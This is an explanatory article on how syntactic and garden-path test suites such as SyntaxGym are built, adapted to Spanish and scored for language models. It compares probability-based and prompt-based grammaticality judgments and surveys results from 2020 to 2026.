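| Condition | Start | Subject | Preposition | Article | Second noun | Main verb | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, matching | The | farmer | near | the | clerks | **knows** | many people |
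| Singular, not matching | The | farmer | near | the | clerks | **know** | many people |
| Plural, matching | The | farmers | near | the | clerk | **know** | many people |
| Plural, not matching | The | farmers | near | the | clerk | **knows** | many people |

Another item in the suite begins *The manager to the side of the architects likes*. The verb is the ninth word instead of the sixth, but the program still finds it because *to the side of* fills the same region as *near*. A region can also be empty, which is useful for garden paths. A sentence about the ship could have a region that contains a comma in two conditions and nothing in the other two.

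The file also includes the success criterion, written as a comparison between named regions in named conditions. Anyone can then run the same test on another model without deciding again which words to compare.

The best region to measure may be wider for human readers than for a model. A reader's slowdown can spill over onto later words, so Huang and colleagues marked the critical word and the two words after it. A model's surprisal at a word measures only how predictable that word is, so a model study can often use a narrower region. But if the critical region is a phrase like *took off*, leaving out the second word would miss part of the effect.

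### Three garden paths with one ending

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two kinds of garden path is harder. If one set of sentences turns on *remained* and the other on *evaporated*, part of any difference could come from the verbs. Lexical matching avoids this by using the same words in different constructions. Patrick Sturt and colleagues did it for two kinds of garden path in 1999, and Huang and colleagues extended the method to a third. One of their items looks like this:

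| What the reader first assumes | Misleading version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The girl gave food to the lamb | The girl fed the lamb **remained relatively calm** | The girl who was fed the lamb **remained relatively calm** |
| The girl came across the lamb | The girl found the lamb **remained relatively calm** | The girl found that the lamb **remained relatively calm** |
| The girl attacked the lamb | When the girl attacked the lamb **remained relatively calm** | When the girl attacked, the lamb **remained relatively calm** |

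In the first row, the girl turns out to have been given lamb to eat. In the second, she found out a fact about the lamb. The third works like the ship sentence. All six versions share the girl, the lamb and the three critical words, so neither the length nor the general frequency of *remained* can explain why one garden path is harder than another. The earlier verb has to change because it creates the ambiguity.

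A sentence with *moved* is ambiguous only if English speakers use *moved* without an object and without a comma after it. Huang and colleagues searched a large collection of American English for examples, such as *Before the cousins moved it was a different story*, and accepted a verb only if they found at least one. A program parsed the search results, and the researchers checked them by hand. For 24 items, they found twelve different verbs for each of two constructions and only nine for the construction with *fed*. They had to use every verb more than once, but arranged the lists so that no reader saw the same ambiguous verb twice.

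Huang and colleagues then asked people to rate how plausible unambiguous versions of the sentences were. If *After the woman moved, the mail disappeared* sounded odd even with its comma, readers might slow down for reasons unrelated to grammar. The researchers rewrote the sentences over several rounds until every condition averaged above 5 on a seven-point scale. They also included some deliberately bad sentences, such as *The gentleman pleased the most demanding follower of quizzes evenly*, to give the raters a point of comparison.

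Plausibility also matters in the misleading part of the sentence. People may find it easier to believe that a girl fed a lamb than that she attacked one, and the more believable the wrong analysis is, the harder it may be to give up. The design changes the verb, so it can't also keep these scenes equally plausible. Huang and colleagues therefore collected separate ratings for fragments like *The girl fed the lamb* to check whether plausibility affected the results.

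The matching also extends to agreement errors. *After the woman moved the mail disappeared mysteriously from the delivery system* is a garden path, and its counterpart *When the magician moves, the cards disappears mysteriously from his assistant's hand* is ungrammatical. The two sentences share their main verbs, apart from tense and number, and the word after the second verb. This allows a comparison between a sentence that readers can make sense of by finding a better analysis and one that has no grammatical analysis.

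Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) reused these items in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* to test a measure of how much each new word changes a program's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, dashes on the screen stood for the words still hidden, so readers could see how long the sentence would be. To match this, Zhou and colleagues gave their program the number of words still to come.

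### What changes in Spanish

Translating a test suite can remove the contrast it was meant to test. Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) made a Spanish version of SyntaxGym by adapting 11 of the English suites and writing 15 new ones (*Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*).

The ship sentence has a good Spanish equivalent. In a sentence that begins *Mientras ella leía sus manuscritos se volaron* (roughly, "As she was reading her manuscripts blew away"), *sus manuscritos* first looks like what she was reading. As in English, the researcher can prevent this misreading by adding a comma, giving *leía* its own object, or replacing the verb with *dormía* ("was sleeping").

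The garden path with *fed* has no Spanish equivalent because *fed* can be either a past tense ("she fed the lamb") or a participle ("she was fed"), and Spanish uses different forms for the two. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues left those suites out. They also have no suites on reflexive pronouns, which account for six of the English ones, probably because the ordinary Spanish reflexive, *se*, has the same form whether it means "himself", "herself" or "themselves", which leaves no different forms to test. Words like *ever* and *any* work somewhat differently in Spanish, so they wrote new suites for these, using the English ones only as inspiration.

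Spanish also has contrasts that English lacks, such as adjectives that agree with nouns in gender and number. For example, *discos* ("records") requires *usados* ("used") rather than *usado*, *usada* or *usadas*. This allows a finer prediction than English agreement does. A model should assign the highest probability to the correct form, and a higher probability to a form with one error than to a form with both. In the noun-adjective suite, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues left out the article before the noun, because an article like *los* would have revealed the gender and number.

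Another new suite tests the subjunctive, a set of verb forms that Spanish requires in certain subordinate clauses. "I don't think it will rain tomorrow" is *No creo que mañana llueva*, with the subjunctive *llueva*. "I think it won't rain tomorrow" is *Creo que mañana no lloverá*, with the ordinary future *lloverá*. Both sentences contain *no*, so a model can't succeed just by predicting a subjunctive after any negative word. It has to distinguish a *no* that applies to *creo* from one that applies to *lloverá*. The English sentences with *ever* include a misplaced *no* for a similar reason.

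Three more suites test word order, which is freer in Spanish but still has limits. *Juan ha comido* ("Juan has eaten") can become *Ha comido Juan*, but not *Ha Juan comido*. An adjective can move in front of its noun, as in *robusta mesa* ("sturdy table"), but *de madera* ("wooden") must follow it.

Much of the material differs between the Spanish and English suites, so a model could score higher in one language simply because the suites for that language are easier. Comparing two models on the Spanish suites is therefore safer than comparing one model's Spanish and English scores.

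### Why the sets are small

People write most of these items by hand, and each item has to meet several requirements. A garden-path item needs a verb that allows both analyses, a noun that makes the wrong analysis tempting, an ending that rules that analysis out, and controls that sound natural. If *the waters* became *the sailors*, few readers would take them for the thing the ship crossed, and the garden path would largely disappear. Gauthier and colleagues call such phenomena "fiendishly difficult" to capture in abstract patterns that a program could fill in, because they depend on fine details of word meaning and knowledge of the world.

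Sentences used to compare models with people have to suit both, and some requirements matter only for the human readers. Huang and colleagues made every critical word at least six letters long, so that readers would be less likely to skip it in a planned eye-tracking study, and kept each sentence short enough to fit on one line.

Session length also limits how many sentences each participant can read. Huang and colleagues' participants read 92 in about 25 minutes, with a question after each one. Forty were fillers. The other 52 covered thirteen conditions, with only four sentences in each because people get used to a construction if they see it too often. Schotter and Dillon regard six readings per condition as the usual minimum, but Huang and colleagues compensated for having fewer by recruiting 2,000 people. The six garden-path conditions accounted for 24 of the sentences, one from each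 of the 24 items they had written. Reading 24 sentences in every condition, with proportionally more fillers, would take two and a half hours at the same pace.

A researcher can write more items than one person could read in a session, because different people can read different items. For example, each of Huang and colleagues' participants read only eight of the 24 relative-clause items. But adding items means that fewer people read each one, unless the researcher pays for more participants.

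A model can read any number of items, so the only limit on how many can be used is the work of writing them. If the grammatical pattern is regular enough, a program can do much of that work. Futrell and colleagues tested a Japanese-language network on *shika* ("only"), which requires a negative verb in the same clause. They created 83 simple items and then automatically generated 2,218 longer ones with one clause inside another.

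## How is a model's response scored?

The last part of a test is a rule that turns the model's probabilities into a pass or a fail. Researchers use several rules, and a model can pass an item under one and fail it under another.

### Comparing whole sentences

The simplest rule needs a minimal pair, which is two sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ only in what makes one of them unacceptable. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, give the example of *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. A program splits each sentence into tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the model's vocabulary, and adds up their log-probabilities:

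log P(s) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂|t₁) + … + log p(tₙ|t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The model passes if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so the totals can differ only at *disgust* or *disgusts* and at *Kayla*.

Comparing total probabilities works less well when the sentences differ near the beginning. *No managers that respected the guard have had any luck* is acceptable. Replacing *No* with *The* makes it unacceptable, because *any* normally needs a negative word. But far more English sentences begin with *The* than with *No*, so the unacceptable sentence could have the higher total, and the model would fail, even if it gave *any* a much lower probability in that sentence.

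A comparison of two sentences also can't express a prediction about four conditions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) turned each inequality in the SyntaxGym suites into a pair of full sentences to use as a minimal pair. It left out the suites that needed three inequalities, which included all the garden-path suites.

### Comparing the critical words

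Hu and colleagues avoid the problem with *The* and *No* by comparing probabilities only at the critical region. Their agreement suites compare two verb forms in the same context. For example, *knows* should be more probable than *know* after *The farmer near the clerks*. In their reflexive suites, they compare the probability of a single pronoun across contexts, so *herself* should be more probable after *The author next to the senators hurt* than after *The authors next to the senator hurt*.

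Keeping the word the same removes its general frequency from the comparison. The agreement suites lack this protection. If *know* is simply more common than *knows*, a model could get every plural subject right while ignoring the subject. Hu and colleagues therefore require the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of an item. A model that always gave *know* the higher probability would then fail every item. (They write that a model of this kind would score 50%, which would be true only if each version counted separately.)

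The scoring rule sometimes depends on a judgment about the language. *What the worker repaired was the plane* is a good sentence, and *What the worker repaired was board the plane* is not. Replacing *repaired* with *did* reverses the pattern, so *What the worker did was board the plane* is good and *What the worker did was the plane* is odd. But that last sentence is not clearly wrong, because *did* can mean something like "fixed". Hu and colleagues therefore use a looser rule than requiring the model to get both contrasts right. They require the total surprisal of the two bad endings to be higher than that of the two good endings, so a large difference in one contrast can make up for a small failure in the other.

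The paper's formulas for these rules are worth checking against its explanations before copying them. In *After the minister praised the building, it started to rain*, the word *After* should make the second clause more probable, which matches the paper's explanation, but the printed inequality has the opposite direction.

### Scoring a garden path

The rule for the ship sentences has three parts. Let A be the version with *crossed* and no comma, B the version with *crossed* and a comma, C the version with *drifted* and no comma, and D the version with *drifted* and a comma. If S is the surprisal of *remained*, a model passes when

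- S(A) > S(B),
- S(A) > S(C), and
- S(A) − S(B) > S(C) − S(D).

The first two inequalities compare the garden path with two of its controls, and the third is the interaction. Here are two invented items, with surprisals in bits:

| | First invented item | Second invented item |
|---|---|---|
| A: *crossed*, no comma | 12 | 10 |
| B: *crossed*, comma | 7 | 8 |
| C: *drifted*, no comma | 8 | 9 |
| D: *drifted*, comma | 6 | 6 |
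| Help from the comma after *crossed* (A − B) | 5 | 2 |
| Help from the comma after *drifted* (C − D) | 2 | 3 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both items satisfy the first two inequalities, since A has the highest surprisal in each. In the first item, the comma lowers surprisal by 5 bits after *crossed* and by 2 bits after *drifted*, so the model passes. In the second, the comma lowers surprisal more after *drifted* than after *crossed*, so the model fails.

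The interaction rules out the possibility that A is difficult only because two unrelated difficulties add up. In the second item, D has a surprisal of 6 bits. Removing the comma adds 3 bits, and changing the verb to *crossed* adds 2. If these effects were independent, A's surprisal would be 11 bits, but it is only 10, so there is no extra difficulty for a garden path to explain. In the first item, the same sum is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 bits, but A has 12. The extra 3 bits appear only when the sentence has *crossed* and no comma, which is when the wrong analysis is possible.

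Counting passes discards the size of the effect. The model satisfies the third inequality by 3 bits in one invented item, but it would also pass with a margin of 0.01 bits. Across the two invented items, the pass rate is 50%, while the average interaction is 1 bit in the predicted direction (3 bits in one item and −1 in the other). A regression on the surprisals, like the ones Futrell and colleagues used, preserves the effect size. With a pass rate, however, one item with a huge effect cannot hide failures on the others.

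### What would guessing score?

Hu and colleagues define chance as the score a model would get if every order of the conditions were equally likely. With two conditions there are two orders, and one of them passes, so chance is 50%. Four conditions have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. If the rule consists of two comparisons that share no condition, such as A above B and C above D, each comparison holds in half of the orders and both hold in 6, so chance is 25%.

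The calculation is less simple when the comparisons share conditions. This happens with negative polarity items, the linguists' term for words like *any* and *ever*. The four conditions are:

- A: *No managers that respected the guard have had any luck*
- B: *The managers that respected no guard have had any luck*
- C: *The managers that respected the guard have had any luck*
- D: *No managers that respected no guard have had any luck*

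A and D are acceptable, and B and C are not. In B, *no* comes before *any* but in the wrong position. To pass, the model must give *any* a higher probability in A than in B, in A than in C, and in D than in B. The highest probability must therefore be in A or D. From highest to lowest probability, the passing orders are ADBC, ADCB, ACDB, DABC and DACB.

Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, and five of those orders pass, so chance is 5/24, or about 21%. Hu and colleagues give 5/32, or about 16%, but the denominator seems to be a mistake. On a suite of 24 items, guessing would get five right on average, while 5/32 implies slightly fewer than four.

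For the garden-path rule, Hu and colleagues put chance "somewhere below 25%", which also seems too low. A has higher surprisal than both B and C in 8 of the 24 orders. In six of those eight, the interaction holds whatever the exact numbers are. For example, if A and D are the two highest, their sum must be greater than the sum of B and C, which is another way of writing the third inequality. In the other two orders, ABCD and ACBD, the result depends on the sizes of the gaps. Chance is therefore between 6/24 and 8/24, or 25% to 33%. (Both invented ship items have the order ACBD, which is why one could pass and the other fail.)

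However, a model without the relevant grammar might score well above or below chance. Its probabilities still depend on word frequency and familiar phrases, which can push every item in a suite in the same direction. For example, the model that always favoured *know* would score 0% on agreement, where chance is 25%.

### Matching the words people choose

Sets with cloze responses, like Ettinger's, can also be scored by checking whether the word people chose most often is among the model's *k* most probable words for the gap. With *k* = 1, that word must be the model's first choice, while a larger *k*, such as 5, is more lenient.

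A model that guessed five entries at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would include the expected word only once in 6,000 attempts. But the cutoff of five is arbitrary, since a model fails whether it ranks the expected word sixth or six-thousandth. A model can also fail despite giving good answers. In the set with *lipstick*, about a quarter of people's responses were not the expected word, and some of those may have been just as sensible.

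A top-*k* score does not compare conditions. A model might list *served* among its five most probable words both after *which customer the waitress had* and after *which waitress the customer had*. It would then pass the first item without using the order of the nouns. To test whether the model uses that order, a researcher has to compare the probability of *served* in the two contexts. A researcher can also require *lipstick* to be more probable than both *mascara* and *bracelet*, which would happen by chance one time in three.

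Hu and Levy used a version of word prediction that has no cutoff for a pass. They gave models openings such as *A butterfly is a flying insect with four large* and recorded the log-probability of the actual last word, *wings*. Comparing these log-probabilities shows which of two models predicts better.

### Split words and unequal lengths

Every extra token multiplies the probability of a sentence by a number that is at most one, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. Length here is measured in tokens, so two sentences with the same number of words can differ in length if a word in one is a single token and a word in the other is split into several.

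One remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, but this can create the opposite bias. Suppose a good sentence has 10 tokens and a total surprisal of 40 bits, and a bad one has 12 tokens and 45 bits. The good sentence is more probable, but it averages 4 bits per token and the bad one averages 3.75, so the bad sentence scores better after the division. This can happen when a rare word is split into several tokens, because the first token often makes the rest easy to predict, which lowers the average.

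Ide and colleagues also tried a milder correction, which divides the total by ((5 + *n*)/6)^0.8 for a sentence of *n* tokens. On the invented pair, it gives about 19.2 for the good sentence and 19.6 for the bad one, so the good sentence again scores better. When they compared the three methods on BLiMP, the large set of machine-generated pairs, the uncorrected total was the most accurate for all six models. One model, Qwen2, scored 80.4% with the uncorrected total, 79.9% with the milder correction and 77.7% with the simple average.

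Results from Ukrainian show how sentence length can affect scores and why dividing by length doesn't always help. Ukrainian speakers use a special form of a name when they address someone, so a man named Oleh is addressed as *Olezhe*. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 300 pairs of sentences involving this form. The correct sentence had the higher probability only 15.3% of the time. The special forms are longer by an average of 0.46 tokens, and dividing by length raised the score to 32.3%, but it also lowered the score on ordinary subject–verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%.

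Length therefore explains part of the failure on names, but probably not most of it. After the division, a model with extra training on Ukrainian text got 95.0% of the names right. Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that a flaw in the measurement would have lowered every model's score, including this one's.

The ship item avoids this problem because its critical word, *remained*, is the same in all four conditions and so has the same number of tokens in each. Items whose critical word changes need more care. Suppose a vocabulary has no entry for *knows* and splits it into *know* and *s*. The probability of *knows* is then the probability of *know* multiplied by the probability that *s* follows, so it can never be higher than the probability of *know*. A program that compared only these tokens would favour the plural verb in every item. Including the next word, *many*, helps because the plural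 verb's score then also depends on the probability that *many*, rather than *s*, follows *know*.

How a model splits words may also affect what it learns. In preliminary work, Hu and colleagues found that versions of GPT-2 they trained on whole words predicted ordinary text well but did much worse on the grammar suites than versions trained on word pieces. The other models they trained used whole words, so part of GPT-2's advantage over them may come from its use of word pieces.

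### Asking the model for a judgment

Many people would test a chatbot's grammar by asking it whether a sentence is correct. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, did this with three OpenAI models. They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight topics in grammar. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. One of the ungrammatical sentences begins *The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired* and ends *was stolen later*, with no verb for *the athlete*.

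The models were right 57.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered "yes" to 74.7% of the questions, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. For a typical sentence, about two of the ten answers disagreed with the rest. Dentella and colleagues gave the same sentences to 80 people, each of whom judged ten sentences ten times. People did far better than the models on the ungrammatical sentences and, unlike the models, became more consistent as they went on.

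Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell possible sentences from impossible ones. An obvious objection is that a model might know the grammar without being able to answer questions about it. They reply that people have claimed human-like language ability for these models, and that no one can disprove this claim if critics may not use a test that works for humans. It is reasonable to hold anyone who makes such a strong claim to that test. Dentella and colleagues also argue that the models must have been able to do the task because they never returned an error message. This argument is much weaker, since a chatbot will produce some answer to almost any question.

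Hu and Levy compared two ways of measuring a model's predictions. The first is to give the model the words *The keys to the cabinet* and look up the probabilities of *is* and *are* as the next word. The second is to quote those words in a question that asks which word is most likely to come next, then look up the same two probabilities after the question. If a model's answers about its own predictions were perfectly accurate, both methods would give the same result.

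They tested six models with three styles of question. For grammar, they used 345 items from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP. Comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves nearly always gave the best accuracy, and the few exceptions in English came from tasks about predicting or choosing words, rather than from the grammar tests. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the answers to questions matched the direct measurements. Hu and Levy did not conclude that researchers should never ask questions. Their point was that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar. (In a small follow-up in Chinese, one model did better when asked about pairs of sentences, with about 80% correct against 60% for direct comparison.)

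Linguists make a similar distinction for people between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. They acknowledge that Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. People make some mistakes because they lack time or memory, and can correct them when given more of either. A model computes its probabilities in full every time, so Katzir takes its errors as errors of competence.

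### The exchange over the 80 sentences

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested the models on Dentella and colleagues' 80 sentences. They wrote a matched partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities within each pair. The models scored at or near the maximum on every topic except center embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in the sentence about the trophy. People had judged only 47.1% of those sentences correctly.

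The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. For example, 43% of people accepted *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical.

They then repeated the test with the instruction people had received, which was to answer C for correct and N for not correct. The bias toward "yes" disappeared in three of the four models. The two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than people, but the two older ones, davinci2 and davinci3, stayed near chance.

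Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one sentence alone. Since people had judged single sentences, they argued, the models should too. They also argued that if surprisal measured grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate good sentences from bad. They found that the best possible cutoff classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

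Those numbers are weak evidence against the original claim about pairs. A sentence's total surprisal depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. One of Dentella and colleagues' grammatical sentences, about a grad student studying an ancient manuscript, has 26 words, while *Gary still perhaps drives to work* has six. A surprisal cutoff high enough to accept the long sentence would almost certainly accept the short one too.

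Leivada and colleagues have a stronger argument about the comparison with people. Passing a matched pair does not show that a model can do what the human participants did, and more than half of the sentences in the retest were new, so those participants had never judged them. They also found a flaw in the retest's scoring. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu, Mahowald and colleagues counted this as the answer C.

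The results for the davinci models suggest that testing sentences singly or in pairs affects scores at least as much as using questions or probabilities. With single sentences, both methods gave scores between 56% and 60%. With matched pairs, comparing probabilities gave nearly perfect scores on seven of the eight topics. Hu and Levy had found a similar but smaller effect with questions, where every model that beat chance was more accurate when the question showed both sentences than when it showed one.

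### Better ways of asking

Ide and colleagues' method combines a question about one sentence with a comparison between two. They ask the model about each sentence separately and record the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The model passes if this relative probability is higher for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a general bias toward "Yes" has little effect on the score. If a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.8 for the bad one, Dentella and colleagues would probably have recorded a wrong answer for the bad sentence, but Ide and colleagues would count the pair as correct.

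On BLiMP, this method raised Qwen2's score from 80.4% to 89.0%, slightly above the human score of 88.6%. The version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions improved even more, from 77.1% to 88.9%, but the version without that training fell from 79.6% to 73.6%. Ide and colleagues also tried putting *The following sentence is grammatically acceptable* before each sentence and comparing the probabilities of the whole texts. The improvement over plain sentences was smaller, but it appeared in every model they tested.

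Comparing sentence probabilities directly doesn't always give the highest score. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on 1,048 sentence pairs and tried eight ways of asking. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did better when judged by sentence probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked.

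Both methods gave high accuracy, but they tended to fail on different pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between the methods, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. For example, if each method got 90% of pairs right, they would agree on 82% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on about 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25.

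Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they did, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no evidence of this. The answers contain information about English grammar, but they apparently don't come from the probabilities the model would assign to the sentences. If so, researchers can't substitute one measurement for the other.

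The order of the options can also make a test invalid. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked 19 models which of two Ukrainian sentences was correct, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten models chose the same position, first or second, on more than 95% of the pairs, so their answers depended very little on the sentences. Training in following instructions mattered more than size. A model with 12 billion parameters answered by position without this training, while a model with 4 billion parameters and the training chose the same sentence both times on about two-thirds of pairs. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, since one of the highest scores for answering questions belonged to a model that was consistent on fewer than one pair in five.

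In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) compared the methods in 101 languages. For the largest model in each of six families, comparing sentence probabilities gave an average of 81.9% before the models were trained to follow instructions and 78.3% after. Asking the models gave about 70% both before and after. However, results differed widely between models, and the trained version of Gemma 4 scored higher when asked (82.3%) than by sentence probabilities (76.1%). Part of the apparent loss from training may come from the test format, since Chen and Jumelet presented the sentences to the trained models as part of a chat and to the others as plain text.

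### When the probabilities are not available

Most companies that sell access to language models do not let users see the probabilities these tests need, so asking the model is usually the only practical method. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. A researcher could estimate the probabilities by having the model continue a sentence many times, but a word with a surprisal of 10 bits would appear only about once in a thousand attempts, so the ship item would need many thousands of attempts in each condition.

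A test can still be fair if people and models do the same task. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) used sentences that Jon Sprouse and colleagues had collected from linguistics articles and tested on people. Liu and Reiter asked five models to choose the more acceptable sentence in each of 1,184 pairs, 50 times per pair. People had done the same task, so Leivada and colleagues' objection that the models had an easier one does not apply.

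People chose the sentence that the linguists preferred about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Liu and Reiter say that an earlier study by Qiu and colleagues, using an older ChatGPT model, found weaker results on this kind of choice than on other kinds of judgment. In the newer study, every model did worst on binding, the rules for which nouns a pronoun can refer to. Telling the model to act as a linguist or an ordinary participant made little difference.

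A model that scores above the human average agrees more closely with the linguists, but it doesn't necessarily behave more like people. Liu and Reiter therefore also compared the spread of scores across topics, measuring how far a model's scores would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. The distance was 1.9 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was furthest from people partly because it agreed with the linguists so consistently.

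## Which constructions do models pass and fail?

In the suites by Hu and colleagues, small language models trained in 2026 got nearly all the garden paths right but failed about a quarter of the items on reflexive pronouns and on words like *any*. Models had trouble with the same words in 2020, when Hu and colleagues first ran the suites.

### The 2020 survey

Hu and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network and a 5-gram model separately on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words of newspaper text, and also tested five ready-made models. Every neural network beat chance, but the best, OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, scored more than twice as high as the worst, an LSTM.

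They wanted to know whether a model's perplexity predicts its score. Perplexity is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of *N* words, it is

PPL = p(w₁, …, w_N)^(−1/N),

which equals 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A model that averages 6 bits per word has a perplexity of 64, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words each time.

Models with lower perplexity were not reliably better at grammar. A recurrent neural network grammar learns from text that a parser has divided into phrases, and it builds a tree of the sentence as it predicts the words. After training on 42 million words, it did better on the suites than the LSTM, even though its perplexity was higher (about 70, against 57). This is probably because the suites test sentences that are rare in ordinary text, so a model could get them all wrong without much effect on its perplexity.

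Hu and colleagues also concluded that a model's architecture (the type of network) mattered more than the amount of training text. Both affected the scores, but removing architecture from their regression worsened the fit more than removing data size did. The evidence is limited because the difference in fit was slight and the largest training set had 42 million words, which is tiny by later standards. The ranking of architectures also depended on the amount of text, since GPT-2 was the worst network with 1 or 5 million words and the best with 14 or 42 million.

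Hu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on 14 and 42 million words, and these scored about as well as OpenAI's original, which was trained on more than a hundred times as much text. But these versions used the original's word pieces, which OpenAI had derived from the larger text. Versions trained on whole words did much worse.

*How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) tests the effect of data size more fairly by keeping the architecture fixed. It runs the suites on twelve versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with three versions for each of four amounts of text, from a million words to a billion. The versions trained on a million words did worst. Beyond that, more text didn't always help, and one version trained on 100 million words beat all three trained on a billion. Another version trained on the same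 100 million words' worth of text scored 15 points lower than that one, so differences in training settings can matter as much as a tenfold difference in text.

Models in the 2020 survey did worst on what Hu and colleagues call licensing, in which an earlier word makes a later one possible. This group has six suites on reflexives and four on *any* and *ever*. Architecture made little difference here, and only OpenAI's two GPT-2 models stood out. Hu and colleagues suggest that licensing is hard to learn because the later word is optional. A subject nearly always comes with a verb, but most sentences that contain *no* don't contain *any*, so ordinary text gives a model fewer chances to learn the connection.

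### The same suites in 2026

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent scores on these suites in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They trained their 500-million-parameter model on about 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news, and their billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The table shows the percentage of items each model passed.

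| Group of suites | Ordinary model, 500 million parameters | Ordinary model, 1 billion parameters | Range of all five billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished first clauses (*After the minister praised the building*) | 94.6 | 98.9 | 98.9–100 |
| Center embedding | 91.1 | 94.7 | 94.7–100 |
| Garden paths | 78.3 | 93.4 | 93.4–98.0 |
| Agreement | 64.9 | 87.7 | 75.4–87.7 |
| Filler-gap sentences and clefts | 77.5 | 78.4 | 74.8–80.3 |
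| Reflexives, *any* and *ever* | 78.9 | 74.8 | 72.2–78.9 |
| Average of the six groups | 80.9 | 88.0 | 86.5–90.0 |

The billion-parameter models get perfect or near-perfect scores on the first three groups. Agreement scores improved most between the two ordinary models, but the larger models still differ on them. Judging by the scores, the agreement group probably has only 57 items, so the 12-point range would be a difference of seven items between the best and worst models.

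The last two groups barely changed or got worse, although the larger model learned from more than a hundred times as much text. The two ordinary models also learned from different kinds of text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect that more text alone will fix these weaknesses in small models.

The average somewhat understates the models' weakness because it gives each group of suites equal weight. Models do well on center embedding, which has only two suites, and badly on licensing, which has ten. If each suite counted equally, the ordinary billion-parameter model would average about 84% instead of 88%.

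Two of the other billion-parameter models write brackets and phrase labels among the words, so they produce each sentence together with its tree. The better of these scored 90.0%, two points above the ordinary model. Among models with 100 million parameters, the advantage of the same method was more than 11 points. Built-in structure may therefore matter less as models grow, although Wang, Tu and colleagues warn that differences in training data make it hard to compare sizes. The remaining two models had meaningless pause tokens inserted between words, which gave them extra computation but no information about structure. They scored slightly below the ordinary model, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the advantage of the trees.

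Nobody seems to have published scores on these suites for the newest commercial models. Scoring requires word probabilities, which most companies do not provide. Commercial models are also far larger than the ones in the table, so the table is a poor guide to what they can do.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to distinguish ordinary sentences from ones in which a program had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then tested it on individual sentences from three test sets, including SyntaxGym. The classifier separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' probabilities did, even though the errors in the test sets were much subtler than those it had learned from.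 A model that fails a comparison of probabilities may therefore still contain information about the grammar being tested.

### Agreement

In *The farmer near the clerks knows many people*, the verb agrees with *farmer*, not with the distracting noun *clerks*. The best recent evidence on published items comes from *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), which tested a range of transformers on 192 sentences (24 items in eight conditions) from an experiment by Wagers and colleagues. The distracting noun in these sentences is also in a prepositional phrase.

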